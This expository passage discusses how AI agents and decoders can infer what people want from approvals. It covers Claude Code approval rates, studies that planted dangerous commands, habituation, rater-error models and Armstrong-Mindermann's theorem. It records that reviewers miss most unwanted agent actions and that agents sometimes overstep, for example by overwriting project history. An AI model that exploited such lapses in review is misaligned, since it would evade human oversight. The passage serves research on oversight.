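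Wrong changes would be the more important test of the formula. It predicts that people also accept fewer wrong changes when the changes are longer, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more faulty programs after training had made the programs harder to read. If that happens with large changes in general, a decoder that uses the formula will treat mistaken approvals as very strong evidence, and will assign high probability to the wrong target sooner than a decoder that ignores the effort of checking.

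## When people approve almost everything an agent asks

Programmers may turn down large changes that would have helped them, but they turn down very few of an agent's small requests. An AI agent working on someone's computer often asks for a yes or no before it runs a command, edits a file or sends data elsewhere. Developers call these questions permission prompts. The target is whether the person wants the action. When nearly every answer is yes, a yes is weak evidence about the target, but it still lets the agent go ahead.

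### How often people say yes

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the rate as 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work.

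Experienced users are also more likely to switch the prompts off. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%, according to Blockchain News's report of Anthropic's figures. Over the same span, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%, so some users may have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic adds that part of the shift may come from people setting up the product to suit their preferences.

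### The value of a near-automatic yes

Suppose 2% of the actions an agent proposes are unwanted, and people approve 95% of the actions they want and 80% of those they don't. Out of 1,000 proposed actions, people want 980 and approve 931 of those. They also approve 16 of the 20 they don't want. The chance that an action is unwanted is therefore 2% before the answer, 1.7% (16/947) after a yes, and 7.5% (4/53) after a no.

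A yes multiplies the odds that the person wants the action by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and a no divides them by 0.20/0.05 = 4. One answer is stronger evidence than the other, as with the Glasgow buttons with unequal error rates, but here both are weak. On average, an answer removes about 0.004 bits of the 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether the person wants the action.

A decoder that assumes a 10% error rate multiplies the odds by 9 for every yes. After ten approvals of the same kind of action, it has multiplied them by about 3.5 billion, when the correct factor is 5.6. Even 5.6 is too high if the person approves out of habit, because then the answers are not independent.

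The overall approval rate in this example is 94.7%, which is close to Anthropic's figures. But very different people can produce the same rate, as the three people in the table do by each approving 97% of requests, so the similarity doesn't show that Claude Code's users are this careless.

| Reviewer | Unwanted requests | Wanted actions approved | Unwanted actions approved | Chance of "unwanted" after a yes | After a no |
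|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything and makes no mistakes | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Catches about half | 2% | 98% | 48% | 1% | 35% |
| Never looks | 3% | 97% | 97% | 3% | 3% |

The approval rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns: how often the agent proposes something unwanted, how often the person approves unwanted actions, and how often they approve wanted ones. To separate these, a developer has to find out which actions were unwanted and how people responded to them.

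### Planting an unwanted action

One way to measure how often people approve unwanted actions is to plant one. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. If people approve 97% of the actions they want and 86.4% of dangerous ones, a yes multiplies the odds that the person wanted the action by 1.1 and a no divides them by 4.5, much as in the example.

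But these two rates come from different groups. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result while replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. An independent replication would be useful.

People did better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who were asked about every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the other seven. If an action had a 2% chance of being unwanted, then at those approval rates a yes would lower that chance to 0.9%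 and a no would raise it to 17%.

People may want some actions that go beyond the task. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of it. They approved the other six actions, which included reading private messages and buying a lounge pass, 32% of the time.

The result also depends on how many bad actions the test contains. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed about a third of the threats, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%. Around 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were being tested on spotting them. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command and didn't know what the study measured. The commands differed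 too, but a test with many threats probably overstates how watchful people are at work.

### Why people stop checking

The usual explanation is habituation: people respond less to something they have seen many times. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so the drop may instead reflect that testers who rushed through more prompts were less careful from the start.

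*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months, so general leniency does not explain the rise. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting just as closely. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the code improved.

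Most of the evidence on time pressure is self-reported. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Wauters's players were also short of time, but the game had no unhurried group for comparison.

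A third possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review.

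Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to be the cause. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve some type of action without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others).

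Some of this trust is reasonable. Checking each of 1,000 requests for ten seconds would take nearly three hours and, at the rate in the example, catch at most 20 unwanted actions. Most of those might be easy to undo. The newsletter Latent Space reported that only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data on agents appeared irreversible. Glancing at most prompts may therefore be sensible, but not when the action is one of the few that can't be undone.

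### A yes is also permission

A decoder can allow for habitual approval by giving each yes very little weight. This protects its estimate of what the person wants, but the approved command still runs. In the example, 16 of the 20 unwanted actions go ahead regardless of how much weight the decoder gives the answers. ColorCode can delete a wrong letter and restore its earlier probabilities, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't undo the mistake.

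In Yan's experiment, another 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still ran, 133 ran because the person said yes when the assistant asked. Choosing "ask" is less cautious than it looks because it only postpones the decision, and these participants then approved 67% of the prompts about actions that went beyond the task. The group that answered every prompt approved 40%, but the comparison is imperfect because the rules people set determined which prompts they saw.

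One yes can also permit far more than the action the person is reviewing. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option, and by June 2026 about half of its active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules approve any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything.

Software that learns from past approvals can likewise apply a yes too broadly. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so it should not by itself count as a wish for the same decision next time. In most of the failures Anthropic examined in its automated check, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. For instance, a request to tidy up a pull request does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. An agent therefore needs separate records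 of what the person has permitted and what they probably want, because a yes can grant permission while giving little evidence of what the person wants.

### Fewer prompts, clearer prompts and later checks

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent works freely with chosen folders and approved servers and asks only when it needs to go beyond them. According to Learn Anthropic, this cut prompts by 84% in internal testing.

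Fewer prompts save effort, but they may not make the remaining answers much better. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so preventing fatigue alone would leave most of those errors. For a third group in Yan's study, an AI model screened the day's 18 actions and asked people about only ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. The right answer to most prompts was now no, yet people approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than when the software asked about every action. Eighteen actions are too few to show how fewer prompts would affect someone who answers hundreds.

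Changing the question looks more promising. As with ColorCode's colours, an answer can carry more information when yes and no are closer to equally likely. An answer can carry at most 0.19 bits when people approve 97% of requests, and 0.96 bits when they approve 61%, as they do with Claude Code's plans. People may approve fewer plans simply because plans contain more mistakes, but a plan also lets them judge whether the agent has understood the job. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% chose a misunderstanding or a wrong direction and 34% a risky command. In addition, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. An agent could ask more about aims and less about single commands, although a sound plan can still lead to a harmful command.

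Prompts could also describe consequences more clearly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of them, people had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone.

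People seem to catch more bad requests when the danger is visible. Wauters's players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action without scrutiny, though they may simply be more careful. But every prompt in Yan's study described the action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and people still approved many actions that nobody had asked for. Clear wording helps a person who is already weighing the request. Researchers could measure the effect of clear wording by showing some people the bare command and others its consequences, with a few unwanted actions planted in both groups.

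The third remedy is to check a random sample of decisions afterwards, when someone has time to look properly. This also supplies the numbers that the approval rate leaves out. If A is the approval rate, x the share of approved actions that turn out to be unwanted and y the same share among rejected ones, then

share of unwanted actions that people approve = Ax / (Ax + (1 − A)y)

With the figures from the example, this is 0.016/(0.016 + 0.004) = 80%. The estimate takes a fair amount of work because 300 approved actions would include only about five unwanted ones. The checker also has to know what the person wanted, and a checker who shares the person's mistake will miss it.

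Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit what their agents do, while 57.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents want such records. Anthropic used an AI model to review past Claude Code sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, so the figures don't give the rate in ordinary use, and the users in the two groups may have been doing different work. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but haven't tested either.

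A later check suits the many edits that a programmer can roll back the next day. Because it comes too late to stop an action that nobody can reverse, the agent would keep its approval prompts for deletions, payments and messages to other people.

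## Telling a consistent mistake from a real wish

A later check can show that a person approved something they didn't want, because it adds evidence beyond the approval itself. The yes/no answers alone may never reveal the mistake.

Suppose an AI drafts letters, and a person approves 80% of the formal ones and 20% of the informal ones. The person may want formal letters and answer correctly 80% of the time, or want informal letters and answer correctly only 20% of the time, perhaps because someone has swapped the buttons. Each answer is equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, and collecting more answers won't change their relative odds.

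Telling a consistent mistake from a real wish requires an outside assumption, such as that people are right more often than not. ColorCode makes this assumption by starting with nine imaginary correct clicks and one wrong one. The conclusion can't be more certain than the assumption. If a decoder starts with a 95% probability that the person is usually right, and equal probabilities that they want formal or informal letters, its probability that they want formal ones can rise to 95% but no higher.

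The assumption also has to hold for the items on which the possible targets differ. The reviewer who approved 70% of convincing failures may have been right about most programs, but was usually wrong about the only ones that could show whether the reviewer wanted programs that work.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Swapped buttons are a simple case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a goal and a decision procedure that turns the goal into behaviour. They prove that for any goal and any behaviour, some decision procedure turns that goal into that behaviour. Their proof uses a procedure that ignores the goal and always produces the behaviour. They assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing the person for longer cannot help.

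Each explanation in the table fits the answers about letters.

| What the person wants | How they choose an answer |
|---|---|
| Formal letters | They answer correctly 80% of the time |
| Informal letters | They answer correctly 20% of the time |
| Nothing in particular | They approve 80% of formal letters and 20% of informal ones out of habit |
| To give exactly the answers they gave | They never make a mistake |

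Scientists often prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the decision procedure. Any explanation that reproduces the person's behaviour needs a program about as long as a description of that behaviour. The explanations in the last two rows need hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest. A realistic explanation also has to specify which mistakes people make and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

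Simplicity doesn't separate the first two rows either. Reversing both the goal and the decision procedure leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a preference for simple explanations can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments for the conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, but the point about opposites doesn't depend on it.

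A hand of poker shows how the same action can fit opposite goals. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his betting that he has the better hand. If she knew Bob's cards, her choice would reveal which she wanted, provided that she acted sensibly. Her behaviour cannot prove that she would, so this has to be assumed.

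The theorem rules out learning a goal with no assumptions, but it doesn't rule out learning one with modest assumptions. People routinely work out what others want and where they go wrong, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and they hope that a small set will be enough for AI systems too.

That hope seems reasonable for goals as strange as wanting to lose every game, but it is harder to justify when both explanations are ordinary. A programmer who wants working code but misses faults may answer the same way as one who only wants a convincing demonstration, and there are plenty of both. Telling them apart requires evidence other than these answers.

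### Questions with known answers

Developers can include items whose right answer they already know, as Shuffle Speller does in its calibration session and Anthropic did with its dangerous command. If a person is right either 80% or 20% of the time, each correct answer to a known item multiplies the odds that the rate is 80% by 4, and each wrong answer divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, three more correct answers than wrong ones bring the odds to 64 to 1, so a few known items are usually enough to detect swapped buttons.

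Measuring a more specific mistake takes longer. If a developer plants 50 convincing failures and the person approves 35, the estimated approval rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The decoder lacked this approval rate in the example of the ten convincing failures, and a test made up mostly of ordinary programs would not reveal it.

The method fails when the developer has the same blind spot as the person. The developer will then either leave out the faults that matter or mark the person's mistaken approvals as correct. It is also hard to use for matters of taste, because a developer can know that a program crashes but not whether this person prefers formal letters.

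### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the right answer becomes clear later, when an approved program crashes or a booking turns out not to exist. Kongsilp used such outcomes to find that customers' approval seemed to predict failure in airline tasks. Yamagata and colleagues used a game's rewards to find trainers who were usually wrong. Unlike planted questions, outcomes can expose mistakes that the developer didn't think to test for.

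People often learn the outcome only for things they approved. Suppose a person approves 78 of 100 programs, and 28 of those later fail. Nobody runs the 22 rejected programs. If all 22 would have failed, the person approved 28 of 50 failing programs, or 56%. If all 22 would have worked, the person approved every failing program, or 100%. Running some of the rejected programs somewhere safe would narrow that range.

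Outcomes can mislead too. A program with a security hole may work for years before anyone exploits it, and until then it counts as a success. Someone who takes flattering advice may still be pleased with it a month later. Using outcomes to correct approvals therefore requires another assumption, that the outcomes measure what the person wanted.

### Three raters who agree

When nobody knows the right answers, developers can estimate how often each rater is wrong by comparing several raters. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for doing this, developed for errors in patients' records. A common version starts by treating the majority's answer to each question as correct. It then counts how often each rater departs from those answers and recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters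 who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The key assumption is that raters' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. If so, agreement is good evidence of the true answer, because independent mistakes rarely coincide.

The method does well when this assumption holds. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three raters labelled each item, and none of them was usually wrong. Dawid–Skene recovered the right label for 88.7% of items, compared with 85.4% for a majority vote. When raters made different numbers of mistakes on the two kinds of item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%, compared with 79.4% for the majority vote. Dawid–Skene can therefore correct one kind of systematic error, a rater's tendency to say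 yes or no too often.

Raters may instead share a blind spot. Suppose three raters judge 10,000 programs, of which 4,000 work, 4,000 fail obviously and 2,000 fail but appear to work. Each rater independently misjudges 10% of the working programs and 10% of the obvious failures, but all three approve all 2,000 programs that only appear to work. The table shows the expected counts and the resulting Dawid–Skene estimates.

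| Raters who approve | Programs | Share that really work | Dawid–Skene's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,920 | 59% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1,080 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 | 1,080 | 10% | 6% |
| 0 | 2,920 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A majority of raters approves 6,000 programs. If we assume those are the working ones, we estimate that each rater approves 94% of working programs and 9% of failing ones. Repeating the calculation changes these estimates only to 94% and 10%. The true rates are 90% and 40%. The method is nearly right about programs the raters disagree on, but badly wrong about programs they all approve.

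No one could detect the problem from the counts, because the estimates reproduce them exactly. The counts would be the same if the 2,000 convincing failures were obviously excellent programs. With many more raters, unanimous approval would be too common for independent errors to explain, but it could still come from either a shared mistake or an easy decision.

A better starting point doesn't solve this, because the wrong conclusion in the example is the best fit. Even if the calculation starts from the true rates, the estimated approval of failing programs drops from 40% to 26% after one round, and then to 10%. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) shows that a better starting point can stop the calculation from settling on a poor fit, and *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to start a similar calculation for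 two AI classifiers.

Even if the rates were fixed at their true values, the method would give a program with three approvals an 88% chance of working, when the real chance is 59%, because it would still treat the raters' errors as independent. Developers would need enough items with known answers to measure how often the raters are wrong together.

People can make the same mistake without consulting one another. *Averaging Bias* (2026) models raters who should approve a text only if every part is faithful to its source, but who approve it when enough parts are. Three such raters could all approve a summary in which nine sentences are accurate and one is invented.

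AI judges have the same problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate a ceiling on how often two AI judges could agree on a false claim. Two judges can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so the ceiling was the lower of their estimated error rates. But Dawid–Skene can count shared errors as correct answers and so underestimate the error rates. The ceiling can then be lower than the rate of false agreement measured on labelled data.

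*JABER* (2026) handles agreement more cautiously. It keeps a joint probability for whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a lasting bias, and updates it with each new judgement. It can therefore treat agreement as a possible sign of shared bias instead of as proof that the label is correct. In the example of the three raters, it would still need a known answer or a judge without their blind spot to tell the convincing failures from the good programs.

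The method's assumptions can fail even when raters are independent. *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid–Skene sorts items into separate classes, so its error model does not fit when quality is a matter of degree.

### Learning how people go wrong

Another approach is to learn the pattern of mistakes from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people moving around a grid in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations and others misjudged risks. A neural network learned how the simulated people turned goals into moves, and the researchers then used it to infer hidden goals.

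The table shows how much of the possible reward a planner earned by pursuing the inferred goal, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person.

| What the system assumed or learned | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People always make the best move | 67% |
| People make random errors, and costly ones are rarer | 80% |
| It learned people's mistakes from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| It learned their mistakes, starting from the assumption that they choose well | 86% |
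| It learned their mistakes without that starting point | 3% |

The last row looks like Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without the assumption that people choose roughly well, the system learned almost nothing useful about their goals, yet it predicted their moves better than any of the other systems. For people who always made the best move, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from the assumption. Accurate predictions of someone's answers are therefore poor evidence that a system has learned what they want.

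One of the successful versions used known goals for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, far more than most developers could collect. Both versions assumed that people go wrong in the same way across similar tasks. The neural network also planned imprecisely. For people who always made the best move, an exact calculation earned 98% of the possible reward, while the learned versions earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the mistakes, though better networks could change that.

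Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, concentrate on the fact that people repeat their mistakes. Suppose someone walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. The standard model treats each day's choice as a separate random error, so it still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. Their method instead assigns probabilities to whole patterns of behaviour, called policies. A policy π has a prior probability proportional to

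exp(β × expected reward from π)

where β sets how strongly the model favours good policies. Each walk along the longer route then raises the probability of policies that take it, so the model predicts the longer route again.

They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The standard model predicted players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human players, even though it had only a single game of less than three minutes to adapt to each person.

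This shows that treating repeated errors as independent can be a serious mistake. But Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the players' goal in advance. If the goal were unknown, four walks along the longer route could mean that the person hadn't noticed the shorter one, or that they liked passing the bakery. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to help infer goals more accurately, but left this to future work.

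A bias can help a system infer what a person wants, if the system knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so a system can't learn anything about the rewards from their choice. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the system can tell which one it is.

### What the person thought they saw

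A system may be able to infer the right goal from a mistaken approval if it knows what the person thought they were approving. In an early experiment, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating an approval as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened, so that this one would count in favour of grasping the ball rather than holding a hand in front of it.

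In their model, the value of an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback has the same form, but uses the features they believe are present:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × weight)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × weight)

Suppose a person gives 5 points to a piece of valid code without noticing that it contains a security hole. If they never notice a hole in anything they review, the weight they give to holes never affects their feedback, so the system could assign any weight, including one that rewards holes. Now suppose they notice a hole in another piece of valid code, with otherwise similar features, and give it −3. The weight of a hole must be −8, so the first piece is also worth −3, not 5. The system can then correct the earlier mistake without asking the person to review that code again.

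Lang and Forré proved that the system can recover the person's true values if combinations of the person's beliefs about the reviewed items can reproduce every output's actual features. In practice, the person must sometimes notice each kind of fault that matters, but not every time.

The system also needs a model of what the person believed, and those beliefs may be as hard to find out as what the person wants. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of the beliefs can replace an exact one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact one allows, and if the feedback still leaves only one possible set of values. An error model can therefore be wrong in its details and still lead to the right goal, but not if it leaves out the person's actual misunderstanding.

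They suggest building such a model from two versions of an AI system, one that understands the outputs well and another that misunderstands them the way the evaluator would. The second might be an earlier version of the first, or the first told to think like a typical evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper contains no experiments. The theory also assumes exact numerical feedback, whereas approvals and rejections contain less information and include slips.

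A robot can also help people notice what they missed. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. They keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. The robot detects which features the demonstrations covered poorly and discards what it had inferred about them. It then asks the user to compare movements that differ in those features, and tells them what to look at.

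In simulations with few questions, discarding the unreliable inferences improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method. In a user study, both this step and the explanations significantly improved the robot's estimate of what people wanted. But the robot identifies neglected features partly by how much the demonstrations vary. If someone always carried the mug too close to people because they misjudged the distance, they would look like a careful teacher who wanted it there.
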